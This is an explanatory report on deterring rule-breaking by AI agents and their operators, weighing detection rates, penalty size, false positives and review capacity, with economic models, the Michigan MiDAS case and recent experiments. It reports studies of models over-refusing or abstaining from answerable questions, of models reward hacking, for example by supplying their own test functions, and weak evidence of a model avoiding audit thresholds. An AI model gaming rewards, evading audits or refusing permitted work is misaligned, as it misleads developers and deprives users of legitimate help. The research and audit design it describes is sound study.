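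Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the fall in rule-breaking lasted while the fall in commenting faded. The lasting fall in rule-breaking is well supported, but it is less certain that commenting recovered, because the 28-day interval for commenting includes both a loss of ten comments and a gain of six. People may have returned to commenting as much as before, or the study may have had too little data to detect a lasting loss.

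Deleting a comment also affected other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, it cut the number of later comments by about 13, from an average of about 28, and the number of those that Facebook removed by about one. So Facebook would have left up about 12 of the 13 missing comments. Fear of a sanction can't explain much of this drop, because Facebook did not show other users that it had deleted anything. The argument probably ended sooner, which may have been good.

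Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author's later commenting or rule-breaking. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network. People can hardly respond to a measure they don't notice, so quiet measures like these probably do little to deter rule-breaking or discourage legitimate activity.

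In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) compared how users behaved after 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They counted users as self-censoring if their posting fell unusually sharply, and as complying if it didn't and they stopped having posts removed. Users moderated by bots were the most likely to comply and the least likely to self-censor, while those who heard from an anonymous "modteam" account were the most likely to self-censor. This suggests that automation doesn't in itself scare people off. But moderators weren't assigned at random, and bots may handle more of the routine cases, such as badly formatted titles, which users don't tend to take personally. The study also identified bots by their usernames, which will have misclassified some.

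*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that restrictions and bans on Reddit reduced harm or participation but sometimes moved the behaviour elsewhere, and that the same measure affected different users differently.

None of these studies distinguishes wrongly punished users from users who had broken a rule. The Facebook study comes closest because it looks at borderline comments, where a classifier is most likely to be wrong, but nobody checked which deletions were mistakes. The studies also cover only people who received a sanction or shared a thread with someone who did, so they miss anyone who heard about wrongful sanctions and never joined. They would also miss the developers who kept Gemini away from their main accounts after reading about someone else's ban.

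### Agents that learn to hold back

When a developer penalises errors in training, an AI agent can also give up work that it would have done correctly. A common scheme gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A model that is right with probability r has an expected score of r − λ(1 − r) if it answers, so it should answer only if r is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%.

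Wrongful penalties make declining more attractive. If the grader marks a share f of correct answers as wrong, even a model that is always right expects only (1 − f) − λf. Answering then loses points whenever:

f > 1/(1 + λ)

This is the same participation condition, with every answer inspected, a value of 1 and a sanction of 1 + λ. A model that always answers correctly should stop answering once the false positive rate f exceeds 18% if λ = 4.5, or 10% if λ = 9. A developer who raises the penalty to discourage errors therefore also needs a more accurate grader.

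No study appears to have tested this by varying f alone, but models can refuse far too much even when the grader makes no mistakes. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small language model with the scheme above on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tested it on 500 other questions that it answered correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps.

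Penalties for wrong answers to the hard questions lowered the model's general tendency to answer, so it stopped answering easy questions too. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same, the model kept answering. Developers usually add a term to training that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull weakened as the model stopped answering. A larger model also stopped answering and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

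A developer could easily miss this collapse, because the average score rises towards zero as the model stops losing points. Che and colleagues avoided it by making the model answer every question and report its confidence, and only then deciding which answers to use. The collapse may be less severe in ordinary agent training, because these were short factual questions in a mixture chosen so that answering everything would lose points.

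Penalising unnecessary refusals also helps. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that when declining an answerable question carried no penalty, false refusals rose substantially and accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 for such refusals worked better than 0.5, and the model still handled unanswerable questions well.

The nearest thing to a test of wrongful penalties is a control experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026). A model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. It received a fixed reward for answering yes without a valid proof, and a larger reward for answering no only if it also listed everything that did follow. In the main version, software checked the list. In the control, the model's lists earned the larger reward at random 77% of the time, the rate at which they had been valid before training. A valid list therefore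 failed to earn the larger reward 23% of the time, and an invalid one earned it 77% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov set the rewards so that attempting a list at first earned a slightly lower average reward than the safe answer. In all four runs with the real checker, the model answered "no" less often for a while and then recovered, and by the end it answered "no" in 68% to 85% of the cases where that was right. In all four runs with random rewards, it almost stopped answering "no". The real checker let the model get higher rewards as its lists improved, while random rewards did not. Random rewards changed both error rates at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from leaving valid work unrewarded.

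*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether training a model to write refusals to harmful requests also changes when it calls a tool, even though the training examples contained no tool calls. Three combinations of model and training method kept 95% to 99% of their tool calls on harmless requests, but Llama-3.2-3B kept only 81%, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on them altogether. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be chance.

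A test of only harmful requests would not reveal this loss. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes both tasks an agent should carry out and tasks it should decline. Its grading instructions count an agent as abstaining if it completes the safe parts of a task and blocks the risky part. That is reasonable when a task contains a real danger, but a developer looking for over-refusal would also need to know how much of the safe work the agent completed.

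## Is it better to detect more violations or to punish harder?

A platform that wants more deterrence can catch violations more often or punish them more severely. In the simplest economic model, it should punish harder, because inspections cost money and larger fines don't. But when some sanctions fall on compliant operators, it usually does better to catch more violations and punish them more mildly. How much better depends on how quickly the harm of a wrongful sanction grows with the size of the sanction.

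### The case for rare, severe sanctions

Deterrence depends on a(t − f)S, so a platform can halve its inspection rate a and double the sanction S without changing an operator's incentive to comply. Police and juries cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders cared only about the average punishment, society would lose least by making the chance of conviction arbitrarily close to zero and raising the punishment to match. He thought this might explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted so few criminals but punished them so harshly.

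Polinsky and Shavell add that the enforcer should cut detection slightly further, even though this allows some harmful acts. People who are only just tempted to offend gain almost as much as others lose, so society loses little and saves money on enforcement.

Suppose that a violation is worth $10 to an operator and that the detector has t = 95% and f = 2%. The operator complies if a × 0.93 × S is at least $10. The table shows three ways to meet this condition on a platform with 1,000,000 actions, all of them compliant because the sanction deters violations. Each inspection costs about 1.5 cents, the price of a verdict from GLM-5.2.

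| Sanction | Share inspected | Inspection cost | Wrongful sanctions | Total loss to compliant operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 54% | $8,000 | 10,750 | $215,000 |
| $100 | 11% | $1,600 | 2,150 | $215,000 |
| $1,000 | 1.1% | $160 | 215 | $215,000 |

The total loss to compliant operators is the same in every row, with an expected loss per action, afS, of about 22 cents, because severe sanctions hit fewer operators but cost each one more. The risk of wrongful sanctions therefore favours milder penalties by itself only if one loss of $1,000 is worse than fifty losses of $20.

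Moving from the top row to the bottom saves about $7,850 in inspections, or about $34,000 if people also spend five minutes on each flag at $30 an hour. The larger saving is only 16% of what compliant operators lose, so the move isn't worthwhile if concentrating those losses makes them more than 16% more harmful.

### What limits the penalty

Most people would rather lose $20 fifty times than $1,000 once. An operator with $2,000 whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth would pay about 22 cents per action to avoid the risk in the top row and 30 cents for the bottom row. If the million actions came from many such operators, the severe policy would do about $82,000 of extra harm, more than twice what it saves.

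Polinsky and Shavell first made the argument from risk aversion in 1979, about people who do break the rule. If a rule deterred everyone and the detector never made mistakes, nobody would be fined, so a severe fine would do no harm. With false positives, some people are fined even when everyone obeys. Polinsky and Shavell note that both false positives and missed violations generally lower the best sanction when people dislike risk.

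A fine also can't exceed what the operator has to lose. In the example, a platform that inspects every action still needs a sanction of about $10.75. If a banned operator can open a new account for $5 and carry on, no inspection rate will deter it.

Operators differ in how much they have to lose, which weakens the case for severity even where large fines are possible. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, found that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below the wealth of most people. Suppose some operators could lose $1,000 and others only $100. Inspecting 1.1% of actions deters the first group, but the expected sanction for the second is only about $1. Deterring both means inspecting 11%, at which point a $100 fine is enough for everyone. Charging richer operators the extra $900 would deter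 no more of these violations and would make mistakes more expensive.

Becker noted a widespread belief that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and cited US data on seven felonies that usually supported it. If so, offenders in his model prefer risk, and replacing frequent mild punishments with rare severe ones would increase crime.

Suspensions have a related weakness. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the first years in prison may be the worst, and that people who discount the future care less about the later ones. Similarly, an operator whose agent is suspended for a year will probably move to another platform within weeks, so the suspension would hurt the operator far less than 52 times as much as a one-week suspension. The platform therefore can't switch from one-week to one-year suspensions, inspect 1/52 as often, and expect the same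 deterrence.

The maximum penalty also leaves no room to punish worse violations more severely. If an operator loses its account whether it sends one unauthorised message or empties a customer's bank account, an operator that has already risked the first has little reason to avoid the second. When one inspection can uncover several kinds of violation, Polinsky and Shavell recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, up to the maximum. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would be $50 for a violation causing $5 of harm and $1,000 for one causing $100.

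### The best penalty when some of the accused are innocent

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* derives the best penalty for its model of honest and fake applicants, in what it calls Proposition G.1. As in the previous section, a share q of applicants are honest, the audit catches fakes at rate p and wrongly flags honest applicants at rate αp, and getting caught costs Δ. If D is what a faker gains when nothing goes wrong, the audit level that just deters faking is:

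p = D/Δ

A larger penalty therefore allows less auditing. Auditing costs c_a × p, and since nobody fakes, the firm's only errors are the honest applicants it flags, who make up a share qαp of the total. The firm's payoff is:

U = 1 − qαp − c_a p = 1 − (qα + c_a)D/Δ

The last term shrinks as Δ grows, so the firm always gains from a larger penalty and chooses the largest one it can. The firm loses something when it turns away a good applicant, but it doesn't bear the applicant's own loss.

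Welfare includes that loss. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that each wrongful flag does harm of κφ(Δ), which rises faster than the penalty. With φ(Δ) = Δ²/2, doubling the penalty quadruples the harm. Multiplying the harm per flag by the share of applicants wrongly flagged, qαD/Δ, gives κqαDΔ/2, so welfare is:

W = 1 − (qα + c_a)D/Δ − κqαDΔ/2

A larger Δ reduces the cost of auditing and lost applicants but increases the harm to the innocent. Welfare is highest where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative with respect to Δ is zero:

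(qα + c_a)D/Δ² = κqαD/2

D cancels, and the best penalty is:

Δ* = √(2(qα + c_a)/(κqα))

The table uses q = 0.5, c_a = 0.2, κ = 1 and D = 0.8.

| False positives relative to true positives (α) | Best penalty (Δ*) | Chance of catching a fake (p) | Honest applicants wrongly flagged (αp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.24 | 19% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.45 | 33% | 6.5% |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 40% | 16% |

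When α doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the best penalty falls by 23% and detection has to rise by 29%. The less accurate detector is therefore used more. The extra auditing produces more wrongful flags, but each one does 40% less harm, and the only other way to keep deterring fakes is to punish harder.

If the largest allowed penalty is 10, the firm will instead audit only enough to catch 8% of fakes. At α = 0.1, this raises its payoff from 0.94 to 0.98 but lowers welfare from 0.87 to 0.78. Real platforms do bear some of the harm, because angry users leave or complain in public. Google promised to stop closing whole accounts over Antigravity violations only after users had complained publicly about its bans.

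Since D isn't in the formula, a platform should respond to a more tempting violation by auditing more and leaving the penalty unchanged. The best penalty is also milder when auditing is cheaper. If c_a fell from 0.2 to 0.02 at α = 0.1, the best penalty would drop from 3.16 to 1.67 and detection would rise from 25% to 48%. This matters for AI agents because software can inspect their actions far more cheaply than police can investigate crimes, as long as people don't have to check every flag.

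The result depends heavily on how harm grows with the penalty. If harm grew in proportion to the penalty, φ(Δ) = Δ, total harm would be κqαD whatever the penalty, and the welfare-maximising penalty would be the largest allowed, as in the dollar example above. If harm grew with the cube of the penalty, φ(Δ) = Δ³/3, the best penalty at α = 0.1 would be 1.96. Neither the quadratic form nor the value of κ comes from data, so the formula is more useful for showing whether a penalty should rise or fall than for setting its size.

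The model also assumes that deterred fakers leave. If they instead stayed and did the same work honestly, as the operators in the section on deterrence could, the platform might wrongly flag them too. All applicants would then be honest, so q would be 1. At α = 0.1, the best penalty would fall to 2.45 and detection would have to rise to 36%, partly because wrongful flags would now weaken deterrence.

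"More detection" here means inspecting more actions with the same detector. A platform could also catch more violations by lowering its evidence threshold, but that would raise α. In the earlier example with normal scores, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises α from 0.05 to 0.19.

### Fines during training

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent mild fines with rare severe ones in training a small language model. Developers often train models on scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the model in training can learn to raise its scores without improving its answers.

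Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps, with 512 answers per step. They audited a random share of the answers. An audit replaced the usual score with a more trusted one, the average from two larger reward models. If the usual score was higher than the trusted score by more than a set tolerance, the model also received a fine:

reward = trusted score − F × (excess over the tolerance)

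They tested audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% and set F to 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the rate multiplied by F was always 1. If only the average fine mattered, all three combinations should have deterred violations equally. To measure quality, two judge models compared the final answers to 300 prompts with answers from before this training.

| Audits | F | Share of answers preferred to the earlier model's | Share of score gain without real improvement |
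|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2%, random | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5%, random | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20%, random | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5%, random | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| 100% | 0 | 75.7% | below 0% |

Across the three random audits with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. But nearly all the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only half a percentage point. The experiment is therefore good evidence against very rare audits with very large fines, but weak evidence that a platform already auditing 5% should audit more.

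Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. In this kind of training, each answer pushes the model towards or away from similar answers, depending on how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. The strongest negative push was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −28.7 with 2% audits. At a 2% rate, only about ten of the 512 answers in a step are audited, and perhaps one of those gets a fine at first. That answer can then outweigh the others in the update.

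This mechanism differs from the one in Becker's model. Training changed the language model's behaviour directly, and large, infrequent corrections changed it less reliably. The language model didn't weigh the risk of a fine, as an agent told about fines in its prompt might. The result therefore applies to developers who set training penalties, and doesn't show how an operator would respond to rare suspensions.

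More audits also gave the model more trusted scores to learn from, so some of the improvement could have come from better information rather than the fines. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing 5% of answers without fines, which raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when the same audits carried a fine. They concluded that deterrence accounts for most of the effect, but they didn't run the same test at 20%, where information would matter more. Auditing every answer without fines gave the best result, so a developer who can get enough trusted scores may not need fines.

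The experiment also doesn't test the effect of wrongful fines, because it treats the trusted score as correct and doesn't vary f. The two judges agreed with that score on only 85% to 86% of test pairs, so some good answers were probably fined, but nobody measured how many. All the audits used one model and one reward model, and the models that Wang and colleagues trained had at most about 2 billion parameters.

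A separate test is closer to wrongful punishment because it used a length penalty that lowered the scores of long answers whether or not they needed to be long. Answers shrank from 424 tokens without the penalty to 152 with it, and the win rate fell to 60.4%, below the 66.6% with no audit or penalty.

Training without any fines could also make a model hold back. Models trained against a reward model built on Llama 3.2, which couldn't check facts but favoured answers that looked diligent, learned to deflect factual questions, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one model and from 21% to 98% in another. The models also invented facts about non-existent laws, towns and studies less often, with the rate falling from 83% to 17% in the first and from 95% to 30% in the second. But correct answers to the factual questions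 fell too, from 41% to 21% and from 35% to 2%, which a developer who tracked only the inventions would have missed.

### Where to look for violations

A platform can also catch more violations with the same number of inspections by targeting them well. Wang and colleagues audited answers that their reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. At a nominal audit rate of 5%, targeting gave a win rate 2.3 points higher than random audits, but the difference could be chance (interval −1.0 to 5.3). The targeting rule also ended up auditing 8.2% of answers, because the two models' scores diverged more as training went on. Per thousand audits, random and targeted auditing did about equally well.

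The model may also have started to avoid the targeted audits. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit. The excess was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid. The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found a much larger advantage for targeting. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test function. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average. An uncaught cheat therefore gained most when few other answers in its group passed. If k of the 16 answers pass and the rest fail, the push towards each passing answer is:

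√(15(16 − k)/(16k))

This is 3.75 when one answer in a group passes and 0.56 when twelve do. Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passes first, and cheating fell from 24% of answers to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget, cheating was at 36% to 52% late in training when they audited groups in random order, and at 46% to 56% when they audited single answers at random.

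Wang and colleagues looked for suspicious answers, while Li and colleagues looked for places where an undetected violation would benefit the violator most. A platform might likewise learn more by inspecting large refunds than by inspecting cases its detector flags as slightly unusual, though no experiment here tested this on deployed agents.

The penalty still had to exceed the loss of the undeserved reward. When a caught cheat received the same 0.5 points as an ordinary failed answer, targeting low-pass groups worked no better than random auditing. The main version gave it −2.5, 3 points below a failure. A score of −0.25, only 0.75 below a failure, also stopped the cheating in the one run that used it. A small penalty beyond the lost reward may be enough if audits target the right groups.

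Li and colleagues also tested Becker's suggestion to audit less and punish harder. In a second task, they audited a random 28% of passing answers and raised the penalty for a caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.94, so that the average reward for cheating matched that of a full audit with the milder penalty. Cheating fell, but the final models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with the low-pass audits. Models trained with the full audit and milder penalty came within about two points of the low-pass models. The same average penalty therefore did more damage when it was rare and large, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

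Raising an already large penalty can also have no further effect, because many training methods rescale the rewards within each group of answers, which limits how far one bad score can push the model. In a group of eight, the strongest push against a single answer is about −2.5, however large its penalty. The other seven answers each get a push of about +0.35, including any cheats the audit missed.

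In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) found that auditing only some of a language model's accepted answers during training reduced cheating and increased the share of correct answers. But they used audits that reveal whether an answer is truly correct, and they assumed that the ordinary checker never rejects correct work. Li and colleagues also assumed a reliable second check, so neither experiment tests wrongful penalties.

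Moya and colleagues also prove that a training record containing only the ordinary checker's verdicts can't show which accepted answers are wrong. Similarly, running the same detector on more actions catches more of the violations it can recognise, but t is zero for any kind of violation it always passes, so no penalty will deter that kind.

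## What does it cost to check the flags, and who will do it?

Software can inspect an AI agent's action for a fraction of a cent, but a person usually needs several minutes to check a flag properly. Many enforcers therefore work in two stages. A cheap detector examines every action and flags those that look suspicious, then a slower, more expensive reviewer, either a person or a stronger model, decides which flags deserve a sanction. Review can prevent most wrongful sanctions, but only if somebody has the time to do it and a reason to do it well.

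### How false positives fill the queue

Suppose a platform inspects 100,000 actions a day, with the same t = 95%, f = 2% and base rate of 1% as before. The detector produces 950 correct flags and 1,980 false ones. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 31 people a full working day.

If the platform has only ten reviewers working eight hours each, they can check 960 flags a day. The table shows how many violations they confirm if they take flags in random order and always decide correctly.

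| False positive rate | Flags a day | Share reviewed | Violations confirmed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,930 | 33% | 311 |
| 1% | 1,940 | 49% | 470 |
| 0.5% | 1,445 | 66% | 631 |
| 0.1% | 1,049 | 92% | 869 |

Halving the false positive rate f from 2% to 1% lets the reviewers confirm 50% more violations, although the detector catches no more. Raising the detection rate t to 100% instead would add only 11 confirmed violations. Inspecting twice as many actions would add none, because the reviewers already have all the flags they can handle and the share of correct flags stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats the number of flags that people can review as part of the choice of threshold.

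At f = 2%, the reviewers leave 1,970 flags a day unchecked. If the platform drops these flags, a violator's chance of a sanction falls from 95% to 31%. If it makes the reviewers check every flag, they have about 98 seconds for each. If it issues sanctions on the leftover flags without checking them, it punishes about 1,330 compliant actions a day. If it lets the flags pile up, the backlog after 30 days is two months' work, and any agent suspended in the meantime has to wait for a review.

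*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated language-model agents that allocated resources and audited the decisions. A heavy load sharply reduced the share of cases the auditor reached but barely changed how well it judged them. Putting the riskiest cases first recovered part of the lost coverage. People may cope less well with a heavy load. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer whose reliability holds up to a certain number of reviews and then declines to a floor of 20%. Sending such a reviewer more actions can let more dangerous ones through, because some arrive when the reviewer is already tired. The simulation assumes this fatigue, so it shows that the effect could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

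Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload at each level of risk. Automated rules would handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo, and people would review actions with large or irreversible effects.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software make many of its fraud findings without a human check. The system, MiDAS, searched claimants' records for discrepancies, determined whether they had committed fraud, and collected repayment by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages, according to a ruling by the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Claimants found to have committed fraud also faced penalties and interest.

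MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that failing to return a questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding. One claimant, David Vela, said the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address and then ruled against him by default. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the state eventually claimed he owed more than $25,000.

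The agency later rechecked its findings from those two years. SBAM, the state's small-business association, gives the final results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier figure of 93%, calculated when the agency had rechecked only 22,427 of about 53,600 cases.

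In all 62,784 cases, the accused person had not appealed. Treating the lack of an appeal as a sign of guilt would have been wrong about 70% of the time.

Investigators were involved in more than a third of the cases, but 44% of those findings were still wrong. The Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) gives one reason. The agency applied the same logic trees even when software had not decided a case alone, and the trees required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to respond. The lower reversal rate doesn't prove the investigators helped, since the cases that reached them may have been different.

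Bad data caused many of the errors. The State of Michigan (2017) reported, partway through its review of the cases with some staff involvement, that 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages. If someone earns $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then loses the job, averaging makes it look as though they earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when they claimed benefits.

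The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A separate lawsuit led to a $20 million settlement, which a judge finally approved on 29 January 2024, over eight years after the plaintiffs sued (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). It covered about 3,000 people, who were due to get back more than the state had taken from them (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Spread over all 62,784 cases, the settlement alone comes to about $319 per case, enough for more than ten hours of checking at $30 an hour.

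### When a review costs more than it saves

Most flags on AI agents involve much smaller losses. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong, how much a wrongful sanction costs and how often the reviewer lets a real violator go:

value of a review = (1 − precision) × share of wrongful flags reversed × loss from a wrongful sanction − precision × share of correct flags dismissed × harm from dismissing one − cost of the review

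Suppose 32% of flags are correct, as in the example above, and a reviewer decides 90% of cases correctly whether the agent is guilty or innocent. A wrongful sanction costs an operator $20, letting a violator go does $50 of harm, and each review takes five minutes, which costs $2.50. On average, reviewing a flag saves $12.16 in wrongful sanctions and causes $1.62 of harm by releasing violators, so it is worth about $8.04 after paying the reviewer.

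Reviewing upheld flags a second time would lose the platform money, even if the second reviewer worked for free. About 81% of upheld flags are correct, so an equally good second reviewer would save $3.38 per flag by preventing wrongful sanctions but do $4.06 of harm by releasing violators. The second review would pay for itself if a wrongful sanction cost more than about $39. A platform should therefore check account closures more thoroughly than brief rate limits, even when the detector is equally accurate for both.

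Reviewing one flag also delays all the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the cost of a reviewer's time, written θ per minute. Early minutes of a review find the easiest errors and later ones find fewer. If s minutes cut the chance of an error from p to pe^(−κs), and an uncaught error costs K, then in the simplest case a review is worth starting only if:

p > θ/(κK)

With κ = 0.5 and K = $20, a reviewer whose time costs $0.50 a minute should check any flag with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If a long queue raises the cost of each minute to $2, the threshold rises to 20%. Reviewers should then check fewer flags, which shortens the queue and brings the cost back down.

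Reviewers may be unable to do anything about the riskiest cases, so selecting those is not always best. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a review can change the outcome, how much is at stake and what the review costs. On its test data, when reviewers could check 20% of cases, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure but left less exposure to errors afterwards. The advantage depends on the test's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

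*The Checking Problem* (2026) adds that reviewing everything is worthwhile only where checking takes much less effort than doing the original work. A reviewer can quickly confirm that an agent made 500 requests in a minute, but finding out whether a customer agreed to a refund may mean repeating the whole investigation.

### How more monitoring can fail to reduce harm

So far, the violators' behavior has stayed the same while the platform improved its checks. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model violators who adapt. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and sanctions the firm, it can pay to redesign its conduct into a modified violation that the regulator must detect again.

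Because the sanction has an upper limit, the game has three possible equilibria, in which each side makes its best choice given the current situation:

- Under full compliance, the firm never starts.
- Under harm until recognition, it breaks the rule until the regulator catches it, and then stops.
- Under persistent redesign, it modifies the violation every time and carries on.

A much simpler calculation than theirs, using invented numbers, shows how all three can arise. Suppose a harmful practice earns a firm $10,000 a week. Each week the regulator has the same chance, d, of recognising the practice, and when it does, it stops the practice and imposes the maximum fine of $50,000. The firm can start again by spending $30,000 on a redesign. Each version lasts 1/d weeks on average and earns $10,000/d. The first version is profitable if it earns more than the $50,000 fine, so d must be below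 20%. A redesigned version has to earn more than $80,000 to cover both the redesign and the fine, so d must be below 12.5%.

| Weekly chance of recognition | What the firm does | Weeks of harm in a year | Cases in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Redesigns every time | 52 | 2.6 |
| 10% | Redesigns every time | 52 | 5.2 |
| 15% | Stops after one fine | 6.7 | 1 |
| 25% | Complies | 0 | 0 |

Raising the chance from 5% to 10% doubles the regulator's caseload but prevents no harm, because the firm redesigns immediately each time. Raising it from 10% to 15% removes most of the caseload and most of the harm. Jin and colleagues' model shows the same pattern: a partial investment in AI monitoring can create congestion without deterrence, and harm falls only once the investment passes a threshold.

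The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, cutting the redesign cost from $30,000 to $10,000 makes redesign profitable at any d below 16.7%, so a 15% chance of recognition would no longer deter it. Operators of AI agents may have very low redesign costs, since they can sometimes change an agent's behaviour by rewriting a few lines of its instructions.

False positives matter here because they take up reviewers' time, and a violation is caught only if the detector flags it and a reviewer checks the flag. If software would recognise 15% of violations each week but reviewers reach only a third of the flags, the chance of catching a violation is 5%, and the firm goes back to redesigning. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review is scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. In the earlier example of the ten reviewers,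 which is an extreme case, more inspection by itself would add nothing.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* applies similar reasoning to competition law and suggests that the reasoning also fits phishing, robocalls and investment scams. It distinguishes detecting one instance from recognising a new pattern of conduct, and argues that when agencies learn new patterns slowly, they encourage offenders to keep redesigning their conduct.

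A chase of this kind can still do some good. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms under adaptive rules and under a regulator that learned by trial and error. Both setups led to a "regulatory chase cycle" in all 30 runs. The learning regulator intervened more often than the baseline, but consumer harm was slightly lower.

### Why an auditor might stop looking

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may lose interest if nearly everyone complies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues at Princeton (not the Meta researchers who wrote about appeals), studies this problem as a game between two AI models. The solver produces an answer and may have an incentive to misbehave, for example by submitting something persuasive but wrong. The auditor decides whether to have the answer checked.

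Checking costs the auditor r_audit. It earns r_catch if the solver misbehaved and pays r_fp if the solver complied. If the solver complies with probability p, the auditor expects to gain:

(1 − p) × r_catch − p × r_fp − r_audit

The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when this equals zero, which happens at:

p = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

The solver gains Ω by misbehaving, but if the auditor checks, it loses the difference between the reward for a good verdict, r_A, and the reward for a bad one, r_M. It is indifferent when the audit rate is:

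audit rate = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

When both conditions hold, neither side gains by changing how often it complies or audits. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, at fixed rates.

The auditor's payoffs determine how often the solver complies. In this basic version, an audit always clears an innocent solver, so r_fp is the auditor's penalty for checking a compliant answer. With r_catch = 10, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 2, the solver complies 9/12 = 75% of the time. If r_fp rises to 8, compliance falls to 9/18 = 50%, because the higher penalty makes auditing worthwhile only when violations are more common, and violations rise to that level. An enforcer that punishes its reviewers for every investigation that finds nothing could therefore end up with more violations.

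A heavier penalty on the solver leads the auditor to check less often and does not increase compliance. With a temptation of 2 and a penalty gap of 10, the auditor checks 20% of answers. If the gap doubles to 20, the auditor checks 10%, and compliance stays the same. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues note that heavier punishment does reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but that offenders also respond to it more than the theory predicts.

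The paradox disappears if the enforcer can commit to an audit rate in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove that heavier penalties or cheaper audits can then only help. In one of their examples, an applicant gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 by lying, and a caught liar loses 4. Any audit rate above 25% makes everyone honest. If the penalty were 8, a rate just above 12.5% would be enough, although the auditor would have to keep checking honest people. Their audits never condemn a truthful applicant, so there may still be a case for milder penalties when some sanctions are wrongful.

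Agarwal and colleagues also consider a judge who makes mistakes. If the solver otherwise behaves as it intends to, the audit rate becomes:

audit rate = Ω/((t − f)(r_A − r_M))

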